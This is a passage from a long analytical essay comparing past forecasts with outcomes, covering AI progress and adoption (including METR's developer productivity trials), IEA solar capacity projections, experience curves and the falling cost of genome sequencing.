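Nardo sees the same division in AI 2027, in which China brings its AI companies and computing power under central control by the middle of 2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Digest respondents also did well on benchmarks but overestimated public concern about AI by a factor of three. Nardo thinks technical forecasters succeeded by extending steady trends, and that politics has few such trends. The division isn't entirely clean, because Kokotajlo also overestimated chatbots' ability to change people's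 minds, which is partly a technical question.

### Remembered for being right

Many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers now return to Kokotajlo's essay because its predictions did well. If a thousand people had written five-year scenarios and one in a hundred had succeeded by luck, ten would look like skilled forecasters today. The essay's success alone therefore cannot show that expecting fast progress is a good method, or that Kokotajlo is a good forecaster. Testing either claim requires choosing the forecasters first and then seeing how they do on new questions.

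The AI Digest survey comes close to such a test. Kokotajlo was already known for the essay when he took part, and he finished 41st of 413, or 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. His colleagues Jonas Vollmer and Thomas Larsen came 10th and 16th. A forecaster with no special skill has a one-in-ten chance of placing 41st or better, so Kokotajlo's result alone is weak evidence. Three colleagues placing in the top tenth is stronger evidence, but they discuss their forecasts with one another, and the AI Futures Project lists only staff who had agreed to show their names. Lifland, who works with them, chose the scoring method and determined the correct answers, though most were published figures.

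Vollmer, Kokotajlo and Larsen all did well on Cybench, where progress was faster than the median forecast, and on public concern, which grew more slowly than the median forecast, so their results do not suggest that they won by forecasting high on everything. Vollmer did worst on SWE-bench Verified, and Kokotajlo and Larsen did worst on RE-Bench. In each case they had expected too much progress. AI 2027, another forecast by known forecasters, has so far overestimated the pace of progress.

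AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It covers benchmark scores, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up its developers' work. Its questions resolve at the end of this month.

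## Where have forecasts of AI run ahead of events?

Since 2025, the leaders of AI companies have mostly been wrong about software by months, whereas the founders of the field were wrong by decades. In a speech Herbert Simon gave on 14 November 1957, published as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), he and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world's chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics took seriously.

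The chess forecast, the easiest to grade, gave a wait of ten years, but the actual wait was forty because IBM's Deep Blue did not beat Garry Kasparov until 1997 (Conversable Economist, 2020). The error was three times the lead time. A forecast date that is too late can be wrong by at most the lead time, because a future milestone cannot arrive before the day of the forecast. Dividing the actual wait by the forecast wait treats both directions alike. The chess milestone took four times as long as forecast, and a 50% score on MATH took about a quarter as long as the Hypermind crowd forecast in 2021, so by this measure the two errors were about the same size.

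The forecast about a theorem is harder to date. A program proved the Robbins conjecture, an open problem in algebra, in 1996, but people can disagree about whether that was important enough. The Navier–Stokes problem was certainly important enough, and AI solved it 69 years after the speech.

Simon and Newell admitted that successful programs were "still very few". One could tell the letter O from the letter A, and another could find proofs of mathematical theorems. They had these first successes but no measured trend to extend. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that some early researchers were also optimistic because they thought chess contained the essence of intelligence, so a program that mastered it would be most of the way to a thinking machine.

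### What the founders actually said

Simon also claimed that within twenty years machines would be capable of "any work that a man can do". Writers usually date this claim to 1965, but Muehlhauser traces it to 1960. It was wrong on either date. Simon's view of which jobs would last has held up much better. In the same passage, he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs that involve rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, or dealing with others face to face.

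Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, said in 1961 that machines might surpass human intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016. In 1967 he was convinced that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation. His most quoted forecast, that a machine would match an average person in three to eight years, comes from a 1970 article in *Life* magazine. The forecast should not count against him, because he denied having said it as soon as he saw it in print, and the article contains other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

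In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which put it between 1972 and 1989. In 1970 he expected a machine far cleverer than any person in about 1994, give or take ten years. Over those 11 years his central date moved 15 years later, and both ranges have now passed.

These men were bolder than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Only the last group was right. Muehlhauser found that hype peaked from 1956 to 1973, and that few experts afterwards discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

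### Always about twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala analysed 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950 in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). They reduced each prediction to a single year, using the midpoint if the predictor gave a range. Of the 95, 34 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. They also tested a popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. They rejected the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the predictor's life expectancy fell within five years of the expected death. They had expected the forecasts to be poor, because people who predict events decades away get no feedback to help them improve.

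Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 paper is best known for claiming that experts' predictions resembled those of non-experts, and that both resembled 15 older predictions that had already failed. Neither comparison supports these claims. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that they had misread a column of their spreadsheet. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and several people, including I. J. Good, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of predictions by researchers working on general AI were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else.

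AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains a different flaw in the comparison with failed predictions. Suppose that in 1985 three people predict AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2010 the first two predictions have failed and the third is still open. Failed predictions are therefore mostly those with short timelines, and they tell us little about the rest.

A simpler reason for caution is that, until a milestone arrives, a dated prediction of it can fail only by being too early, so all 15 failures had to be overestimates of progress. This is the reverse of early-grading bias. Lists of famous mistakes have a similar problem. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* covers 23 forecasters from 1950 to 2025, and all but one expected an event too soon. Because such a list includes only missed deadlines, it leaves out almost everything that came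 sooner than people expected.

Early public predictions do seem to have been bolder than later ones. AI Impacts counted six from before 1980, and all six gave a wait shorter than 30 years, the median for the whole collection. If early and late predictions had come from the same distribution, that would happen less than 2% of the time.

### Driverless cars and household robots

In the 2010s, companies gave dates for driverless cars. John Zimmer, then president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted in 2016 that they would provide most of Lyft's rides within five years. In 2018 Waymo, Google's sister company, announced plans to build up to 20,000 driverless Jaguars in the first two years of production, starting in 2020, enough for about a million trips a day. In 2019 Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said he expected a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

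The basic technology arrived not long after these dates. In October 2020 Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix. The forecasts were further off about how fast such services would spread. By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 American cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). It is now growing quickly. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes an expansion that took about a week.

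Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. That is a twentieth of the million daily trips in the 2018 plan. Even if Waymo completed as many rides in the rest of the country, the total would be only a tenth of the plan, four years after the planned date. Hubbard also found that nearly half of the miles Waymo drives in the state carry no passenger and so earn no fare.

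Waymo also admits riders in stages. Compton reports that in early September the company began gradually opening its service in San Diego and Tampa, where many people had signed up for access. About six weeks later, Waymo announced in *From the road* (2026) that anyone in those cities could hail a ride. A company that enters cities one at a time and opens each one gradually will take years to cover a country, however well its cars drive.

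Fewer people gave dates for household robots. In 2006 South Korea's information ministry planned for a robot in every home between 2015 and 2020, which did not happen. The AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted too early a date for robots folding laundry. Some forecasters were much more careful. John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's AI laboratory, said in 1978 that domestic robots were five to 500 years away, a range so wide that it is almost certain to be right but is of little use.

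### Radiology, from a test result to a changed job

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) compares the remark with figures from the Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute. The number of American radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The institute projects that supply will grow by another 26% by 2055 and that the present shortage will continue.

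Hinton predicted how well software would read scans, and from that drew a conclusion about radiologists' jobs. The employment figures show that he was wrong about the jobs. They don't settle whether his forecast about the software was right, because it may beat radiologists at finding one disease on one kind of scan and do badly on others. They also don't show how many radiologists hospitals would have hired without AI.

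A good test result may not change a job much, because a program can do well in a test without being reliable enough to work alone. Suppose that in a test, a program correctly classifies 95% of scans with a certain disease and 95% of those without it. A hospital then uses it on 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the disease. The program finds 95 of them, but it also wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 healthy patients. Only about one in six of the flagged scans shows the disease, so a doctor has to look at all of them.

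Rare cases are harder still. If a disease affects one patient in 10,000, a test set of 1,000 ordinary scans has less than a 10% chance of including an example. Without one, the test can't show whether the AI detects the disease, though patients expect a radiologist to recognise it.

Someone must also accept *liability* for a missed tumour. If the hospital or its insurer wants a radiologist to sign every report, the radiologist will want to examine every image, and the program will save much less time. *Cost and integration* are further obstacles. The hospital has to connect the program to its scanners and patient records, check it on its own patients, and train staff to use it. It may have to repeat all this for each disease that needs a different program.

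Suppose the program overcomes all these obstacles and halves the time needed to read a scan. If a radiologist spends half her day reading scans and the rest on procedures and talking to other doctors, the work per patient falls by only a quarter. If faster service then leads doctors to order a third more scans, the hospital needs as many radiologists as before (0.75 × 1.33 = 1). A forecast of employment based only on the test score would have missed all these steps. We don't know how much each of them contributed to the real outcome in radiology.

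### Experienced programmers who expected to be faster

METR has measured some of these obstacles directly in software. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025 with 16 experienced developers. They worked on open-source projects that averaged more than 1.1 million lines of code, and they had an average of five years' experience on them. Each developer listed real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then chose at random whether to allow AI on each task. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without.

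METR also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result, and offered to pay them for accuracy.

| Who | Effect of AI on time per task |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%, so its size is uncertain, but even a 2% slowdown is far from what anyone forecast. The developers were reasonably good at judging which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between expected and actual times. But they misjudged the effect of AI, even after weeks of using the tools.

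METR examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and they spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. They reported that the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge that people build up on an old project. The slowdown was greater on tasks the developers knew well. METR warned against applying the result to small new projects or unfamiliar code, where AI might save a great deal of time.

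Unlike the other errors, this one concerned tools that already existed rather than future progress. The forecasters misjudged what those tools were doing for people at the time.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The estimate for new developers was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, and both intervals include no effect.

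Becker and colleagues think the true time savings were probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but two with AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made it easier to say no. The 24% saving that developers had wrongly expected in early 2025 lies well inside the later interval for the returning group, so their forecast may have become true within a year.

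People's own reports are still an unreliable measure of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of how much AI multiplied the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2. One explanation is that people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard for their data. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the published work of two, and was confident that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group.

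By November 2026 the differences between models had become easier to measure. In a pilot for *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a program run faster and randomly assigned each person one of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. Everyone had AI, so the pilot could not measure how much either model helps compared with working without AI.

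### Test scores, revenue and output

These cases suggest that forecasters underestimate how well AI will do on tests and overestimate how much it will change the world outside them. Cotra mentioned this as the usual criticism when she graded her own forecasts. Driverless cars, radiology and the first developer trial fit this pattern, as does newer evidence on software companies.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, at 718 firms. Because firms adopted AI at different times, the study could compare changes at firms that had just adopted it with changes over the same period at firms that had not. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the gains did not fully carry over into more software or different staffing. With agents, the bottleneck was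 code review, in which colleagues check each change before it goes into the product. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

Revenue does not fit the division between test results and use outside tests. It measures use outside tests, but the AI Digest respondents, who were close on several benchmarks, forecast only about half of what the leading AI companies earned. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI rather than what they get out of it, so it can grow faster than forecast while output lags behind. A firm can buy subscriptions for all its programmers in an afternoon, but may need months to reorganise how they check one another's code.

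People have also overestimated how well AI would do on tests. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection of public forecasts, grades twelve that came due in 2025, and nine expected too much. One predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult academic questions, but the best result was 37%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which was about nine months too early. The collection includes a warning that people who expect impressive AI are more likely to publish striking near-term predictions, so nine out of twelve is not a fair estimate of how often forecasters in general are too optimistic.

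A better predictor of the direction of the error may be how much has to change besides the AI. A benchmark needs only a system and someone to score it, and revenue needs only a willing buyer. A driverless taxi service needs permits, cars and depots in every city, and a hospital adopting AI needs new software, new routines and somebody to take responsibility. This explains most of the recent cases, including revenue. It does not explain Simon and Newell's chess forecast, which depended only on a computer and a program and failed because they misjudged how hard the problem was.

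Bottlenecks of this kind also do not last for ever. METR spent 11 weeks in the autumn of 2026 examining how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a company that can change its own routines without asking anyone. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's assessment that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with 80% of the acceleration tentatively credited to AI. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

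## How far off were forecasts of solar power, and why?

AI forecasts can be checked against only about ten years of results, but the record for solar power goes back much further. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments, publishes an annual *World Energy Outlook* that projects how much solar capacity the world will add. Auke Hoekstra, a researcher at Eindhoven University of Technology, compared the projections in 13 editions with what the world then built. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Why Does the IEA Always Underestimate Solar Energy's Rapid Growth* (2017) quotes his conclusion that every edition since 2002 had assumed the industry "would hardly grow or even contract".

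### Four projections and what the world built

Analysts measure solar capacity, the power panels deliver in full sun, in gigawatts (GW). A large nuclear reactor has a capacity of about one gigawatt, but it produces far more electricity over a year than one gigawatt of solar panels because it also runs at night.

| Projection | Yearly additions projected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 edition | About 22 GW on average to 2035 | About 195 GW on average from 2012 to 2025 |
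| Early 2016 | 50 GW, level and then falling from 2017 | Almost 135 GW in 2020 |
| 2018 edition | A steady decline until 2035 | 605 GW in 2025 |
| 2025 edition | 540 to 650 GW on average to 2035 | 605 GW in 2025, probably less in 2026 |

The IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2012* (2012) projected that total solar capacity would grow from 67 GW in 2011 to just over 600 GW in 2035, according to pv magazine's *IEA renewables to rival coal by 2035*. Capacity had already reached about 2,800 GW by the end of 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026). The IEA put additions in 2025 alone at 605 GW, as reported in pv magazine's *The world added 605 GW of new PV capacity in 2025* (2026), which is about as much as it had projected for total capacity in 2035. The 2012 outlook also projected that renewables would supply 31% of electricity in 2035 and that solar would supply 7.5% of that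 renewable electricity, or about 2.3% of the total. Solar's share of all electricity passed 8% in 2025.

Later projections started higher but were just as flat. Business Insider's *One chart shows how solar energy growth is skyrocketing compared to predictions* (2024) describes the projection from early 2016, and PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records* gives the result for 2020. The 2018 edition again projected that yearly additions would shrink, according to pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018). In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found it puzzling that the agency raised its starting point every year to match the latest installations but never seemed to change the trend that followed.

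The size of each miss depends a little on whose count is used. The trade association SolarPower Europe puts additions in 2025 at 664 GW, according to pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026). Some countries report the direct current that panels produce, and others report the alternating current that a plant can feed into the grid. This still confuses the statistics, according to de l'Epine (2026), who manages market reporting for an IEA research programme. The two totals differ by 59 GW, which is more than the 2016 projection for the whole yearly market but small compared with the errors in the table.

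The newest projections are flat again. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* gives the average annual additions projected in the 2025 edition. In November 2026 the IEA forecast 3,600 GW of additions from 2026 to 2031 (Touriño Jacobo, 2026, *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*), an average of 600 GW a year, which is almost exactly the 2025 level.

A forecast of flat yearly additions may be right this time. Growth in additions slowed from 85% in 2023 to 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025. pv Europe's *Global solar installations hit record 664 GW 2025* reports that SolarPower Europe expects additions to fall 8% in 2026, the first fall in over two decades, largely because of policy changes in China. The agency has also revised some forecasts downwards, including its forecast for growth in all renewable power by 2030, which it cut from 5,500 GW to 4,600 GW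 in October 2025, according to RTÉ's *IEA trims renewables outlook as US policy shifts*. But a forecaster who predicts a plateau every year will eventually be right, so one accurate forecast would not show that the agency's method has improved.

### Scenarios that follow stated policy

The IEA replies to its critics that its long-range figures are scenarios, not forecasts. *World Energy Outlook 2024* (2024) says its main scenario gives a sense of the "direction of travel" under prevailing policies. Evans (2026) explains in Carbon Brief's guide to the latest edition that this scenario includes only policies that governments have firmly developed and does not assume that they will keep all their promises. If governments do more, the world can build more solar power than the scenario included without the IEA having made a mistake.

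This is a fair defence of part of the record, but the agency also publishes short-range figures that it does call forecasts. *‘Exceptional new normal’* (Evans, 2021) reports that in May 2021 the agency forecast nearly 40% more growth in wind and solar for that year than it had twelve months earlier. The agency had at first expected the pandemic to badly disrupt construction, which explains some of the gap, but the new figure was also more than 25% above one from only six months before. The biggest change was in China, where developers were going ahead with more unsubsidised projects than the agency had expected. The agency had misjudged whether solar paid for itself, rather than what governments would do.

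The defence also doesn't explain the low figures in scenarios with ambitious policies. In pv magazine, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer describe a study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022. In the 2022 edition's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions by 2050, yearly solar additions peak at 657 GW in 2040, only about 9% above what the world added in 2025. The agency builds that scenario backwards from a climate target, so it is one possible route, not an upper limit on solar growth. Still, its solar figures are low even though it assumes whatever policies the target requires.

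A preference for fossil fuels doesn't explain the whole pattern either. Carbon Brief's *Why solar keeps being underestimated* shows that projections by Greenpeace, an environmental group with reason to favor solar, were also consistently too low.

### A ten-year cost fall in under two years

Projections of solar costs were also too pessimistic. In *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, Way, Ives and colleagues (2022) looked at 2,905 projections from nine modelling teams. The teams used integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate and inform the UN's climate panel. The projected fall in the cost of a solar installation from 2010 to 2020 averaged 2.6% a year, and none of the teams projected a fall of 6% or more a year. The cost actually fell by 15% a year.

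The gap between 2.6% and 15% compounds every year. If cost falls by a fraction *r* each year, after ten years it is (1 − *r*)¹⁰ of what it was.

| Yearly fall | 2020 cost of an installation that cost $100 in 2010 |
|---|---|
| 2.6% (average projection) | $77 |
| 6% (above every projection) | $54 |
| 15% (actual) | $20 |

The average projected cost for 2020 was almost four times too high, and even the lowest was more than two and a half times too high. Falling 15% a year, the cost reached $77 in under 20 months. The average projection was that this would take ten years, so the error was about 84% of the lead time, slightly more than the Hypermind crowd's error on MATH.

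These projections started from 2010, even though the teams reported them in 2014, several years into the fall. Way and colleagues point out that modellers call such figures projections because they do not intend them as forecasts, and conclude that using them as forecasts would have been a bad idea even under the stated assumptions.

All 2,905 projections erred in the same direction, but they came from only nine teams, which were not fully independent. According to Carbon Brief, modellers often calibrate their scenarios for the UN's climate panel to the IEA's, so an error at the agency can spread to many others. The projections are very strong evidence that these models were wrong about solar, but they represent far fewer than 2,905 separate mistakes.

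### The experience curve

An *experience curve*, also called Wright's law, is the regularity that cost falls by a roughly constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. As a formula:

*c* = *c*₀ (*x* / *x*₀)^(−*b*)

Here *c*₀ is the cost when manufacturers have made *x*₀ units in total, *c* is the cost when they have made *x*, and *b* sets how steeply cost falls. Koomey puts the historical fall in solar's cost at 20% to 25% for each doubling of the total units made. With a 20% fall, *b* is about 0.32.

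Suppose panels cost $1.00 per watt when the world has installed 400 GW, and the price falls 20% each time installed capacity doubles. Panels then cost $0.80 at 800 GW and $0.64 at 1,600 GW. At $0.80, solar is cheaper than other power sources in more places than at $1.00, so orders rise, manufacturers reach the next doubling sooner, and the lower price brings in more orders.

The speed of this loop depends on whether sales grow. If the world starts with 400 GW and adds 100 GW every year, it reaches 1,600 GW after twelve years. If yearly additions instead grow by 30% a year from 100 GW, it takes about five. A modeller who assumes flat sales will therefore forecast slow cost reductions, which then make flat sales look reasonable.

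Koomey thinks even the flat path is inconsistent, because in the example panels become 36% cheaper over those twelve years but buyers don't increase their orders. He suspects the agency treated policy as the main, or perhaps only, driver of solar. In the 2017 edition, renewing policies that were due to expire almost doubled projected yearly installations by 2040, and more aggressive policies about doubled them again.

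### Floors and caps

Many modellers did include the experience curve, but they limited its effect. Their models typically search for the cheapest way to supply energy over many decades, and many assume that future costs are known perfectly. With an unrestricted experience curve, the cheapest plan may be to build huge amounts of solar almost at once, because early construction makes later construction cheaper. No country could build that fast, so modellers added *floor costs*, below which the cost of a technology can never fall, and *caps* on how quickly it can spread.

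Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the assumed minimums, and they know of no evidence that such minimums exist. Koomey recalls that the US government's energy model had similar limits around 1999, with three levels of restriction that held back wind power even when researchers tested high carbon taxes.

These limits explain why the errors went in one direction. A modeller who doesn't know the true cost floor may set it too high or too low, but only a floor that is too high affects the projection, because it stops the projected cost from falling. Caps have the same one-sided effect, so honest uncertainty about limits can still make a projection too pessimistic.

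The loop is a plausible but unproven explanation. Way and colleagues say that cumulative production accompanies things that lower costs, such as research and effort, but does not lower costs directly. A simpler rule, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, has been about as accurate in tests on past data as the rule based on cumulative production. The two rules are hard to tell apart because production of improving technologies has usually grown at a steady rate for decades.

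When Way and colleagues tested the experience curve on past solar costs, they also used the amounts of solar the world later built, which real forecasters can't know in advance. A forecaster who combined the same curve with the IEA's 2012 projection would have expected only about three doublings of total installed capacity between 2011 and 2035, enough to halve the cost. Capacity doubled more than five times by 2025, enough to cut the cost by about 70% at the same rate. A cost forecast can therefore be far too high even with the right curve if it underestimates how much solar will be built. One published forecast, made in 2010 with the simple form of Wright's law, avoided this problem. It predicted solar costs in 2020 far more accurately than any forecast from the IEA or the modelling teams at the time.

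### Experts against trend lines

Experts may know about factories, materials and designs that a trend line leaves out. In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested whether this knowledge makes forecasts more accurate. For six energy technologies, they collected the ranges that experts had given for future costs in *expert elicitations*, surveys that ask specialists for probabilities as well as a best guess. They also worked out the ranges that trend models would have given in various past years. Some models used the fall in cost per doubling of production, and others the fall per year. They compared both sets of ranges with actual costs in 2019.

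The 2019 costs fell inside the models' ranges more often than inside the experts'. A wide range is more likely to contain the outcome even if the forecaster knows nothing, and in the forecasts that Meng and colleagues made for 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower. But the models' medians were also closer to the actual costs, so the models did better for reasons beyond the width of their ranges.

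All the methods, including the trend models, underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Excessive caution by experts cannot explain the trend models' errors, because those models include neither a minimum cost nor experts' doubts about the future. Costs must have fallen faster than past trends implied, at least for these technologies in these years. However, the sample is small, and Meng and colleagues could include only technologies that experts had already been surveyed about.

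*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* reports that the cost of wind power also fell far more between 2015 and 2020 than experts had predicted in 2015. When researchers repeated the survey in 2020, experts expected costs in 2050 to be half the level predicted in 2015.

### Energy technologies that disappointed

Solar is a famous example because it surprised people, so it is a poor guide to technology in general. According to Way and colleagues, the inflation-adjusted costs of the vast majority of technologies have stayed roughly constant. Coal, oil and gas cost about the same as they did 140 years ago, because better extraction methods have only made up for using up the easiest deposits.

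Nuclear power's output grew about as fast in the 1970s as that of solar, wind and batteries has in recent decades, but its costs rose and its growth levelled off. Carbon capture and storage, which traps carbon dioxide from industry or power stations and buries it, has not become any cheaper in fifty years of commercial use. Anyone who had applied solar's 20% fall in cost per doubling to either technology would have badly overestimated progress, as forecasters in the 2022 tournament did for hydrogen and for machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

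The direction of forecast error varies even among renewables. In October 2025 the IEA lowered its growth outlook for offshore wind by about a quarter from the year before, citing policy changes, supply bottlenecks and rising costs (*Global renewable capacity is set to grow strongly, driven by solar PV*).

Some of these disappointments are linked to the error on solar. Supply has to meet demand in a scenario, and Lopez, Keiner and Breyer report that the agency's projections of total energy demand were largely accurate, so if its projections for solar were too low, those for something else had to be too high. Carbon Brief's article says that the projections gave large roles to biomass, nuclear power, and coal with carbon capture. The modellers were too pessimistic about a technology that was improving quickly and relied on others that were not, so their error was not pessimism about technology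 in general.

One possible reason for the difference is how the technologies are made. Factories make solar panels and battery cells by the million, which gives manufacturers many chances to improve them, whereas companies build nuclear plants a few at a time, often to different designs. In Meng and colleagues' forecasts for 2030, the trend models gave lower costs than the experts did for technologies made from many small units. That fits the explanation, but six technologies are too few to establish it.

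### What carries over to AI

Forecasters of both solar power and AI have updated their estimates of the current level without changing the pace of progress they expect. The agency raised its starting point every year but kept its forecast flat from there, and AI researchers in 2022 put many milestones five or ten years away, much as their predecessors had in 2016. Forecasters in both fields also assumed limits with little evidence. Solar modellers built minimum costs into their models, and some members of the 2025 panel thought FrontierMath scores were about to level off shortly before the scores more than quadrupled.

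Solar's rates of improvement do not carry over to AI. The cost of a panel can fall by the same percentage for decades because its only fixed lower limit is zero, whereas a benchmark score soon reaches its maximum. METR's time horizon is more comparable to solar costs because it has no maximum, although some doublings may be harder than others.

Experience curves also describe industries that make much the same product over and over. An AI company trains a few models, each different from the last, and forecasters want to know what new things a model will do as well as what it will cost. AI may have its own feedback loop, since better models bring in revenue to pay for more computing power, and companies now use them for some of the research on their successors. The evidence for this loop covers a few years, whereas solar power has been in commercial use since 1958.

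Solar is also a counterexample to the idea that forecasters are too optimistic when many things besides the technology have to change. Solar farms need land, permits and grid connections, but they spread much faster than projected. Part of the reason may be that people can also buy small solar systems, whereas a driverless taxi service cannot start with a single household. Pakistan added around 10 GW of solar in 2025, almost all of it in small systems close to the users, some with no grid connection.

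Constraints outside the technology have begun to matter for solar too. De l'Epine reports that grid operators increasingly have to turn away power from solar plants, which makes the plants less profitable. Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expect the world to add 1,000 GW of solar capacity a year before 2030, but de l'Epine thinks that cannot happen until markets in Africa and Latin America develop.

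## What do forecasts of genome sequencing and computing show?

Solar costs fell fairly steadily for decades, so forecasters could have done well just by extending the trend. Genome sequencing and computing were harder to forecast this way, because a long trend in each suddenly changed. The cost of sequencing began to fall much faster in 2008, while processor clock speeds almost stopped rising in the mid-2000s after decades of growth.

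### The cost of reading a genome

Sequencing means finding the order of the chemical letters, or bases, in DNA. A human genome has about three billion of them. Since 2001, the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) has tracked the cost of sequencing at the laboratories it funds. The figures come from Wetterstrand and LoTempio's *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

| Period | Cost per genome at start | Cost at end | Average fall |
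|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% a year |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% a year |
| October 2011 to April 2015 | $7,743 | $4,211 | 16% a year |
| April to October 2015 | $4,211 | $1,245 | 70% in six months |
| October 2015 to 2022 | $1,245 | About $500 | About 12% a year |

Until 2007 the laboratories used refined versions of Sanger sequencing, a method that reads fragments of 500 to 600 bases. From January 2008 the figures are for newer machines that read much shorter fragments but handle huge numbers of them at once. The 2015 drop came with another new machine, Illumina's X Ten.

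In October 2007, a forecaster extending the trend of the previous six years would have expected sequencing a genome to cost $1.3 million in October 2011, about 170 times the actual cost. In October 2011, a forecaster extending the trend since 2007 would have expected a cost of about $8 in October 2015, roughly 1/150 of the actual cost. The method and the four-year lead time were the same, but the errors were in opposite directions.

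Their errors in time are just as close in size. On the older trend, the cost would have taken 16 years to fall to $7,743, but it took four. That is a quarter of the expected time, about the same fraction as for a score of 50% on MATH. On the newer trend, the cost would have fallen to $1,245 in 13 months, but that also took four years.

The size of the break in 2008 depends on the measure. NHGRI calculates most of its genome costs by multiplying the cost of a million bases by the length of a genome and the number of times a laboratory needs to read each base. Between October 2007 and April 2008, the cost of a million bases fell from $397 to $15, a factor of 26. The cost of a genome fell only by a factor of five, because short fragments are harder to put in the right place and NHGRI therefore assumed 30 readings of each base instead of six. NHGRI also excludes some costs from the series, including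 quality control and most of the analysis of the finished data.

### Targets set in advance

Between 1988 and 2006, scientists and their funders set several targets that we can compare with these costs.

| Target | Set in | Due | Reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| First human genome, for $3 billion of US money | 1988 | About 2005 | 2003, for $2.7 billion |
| Sequencing 100 times cheaper | 2002 | 2007 | 2008 |
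| A genome for $100,000 | 2004 | October 2009 | Between July and October 2009 |
| A genome for $1,000 | 2006 | 2016 | 2019 |

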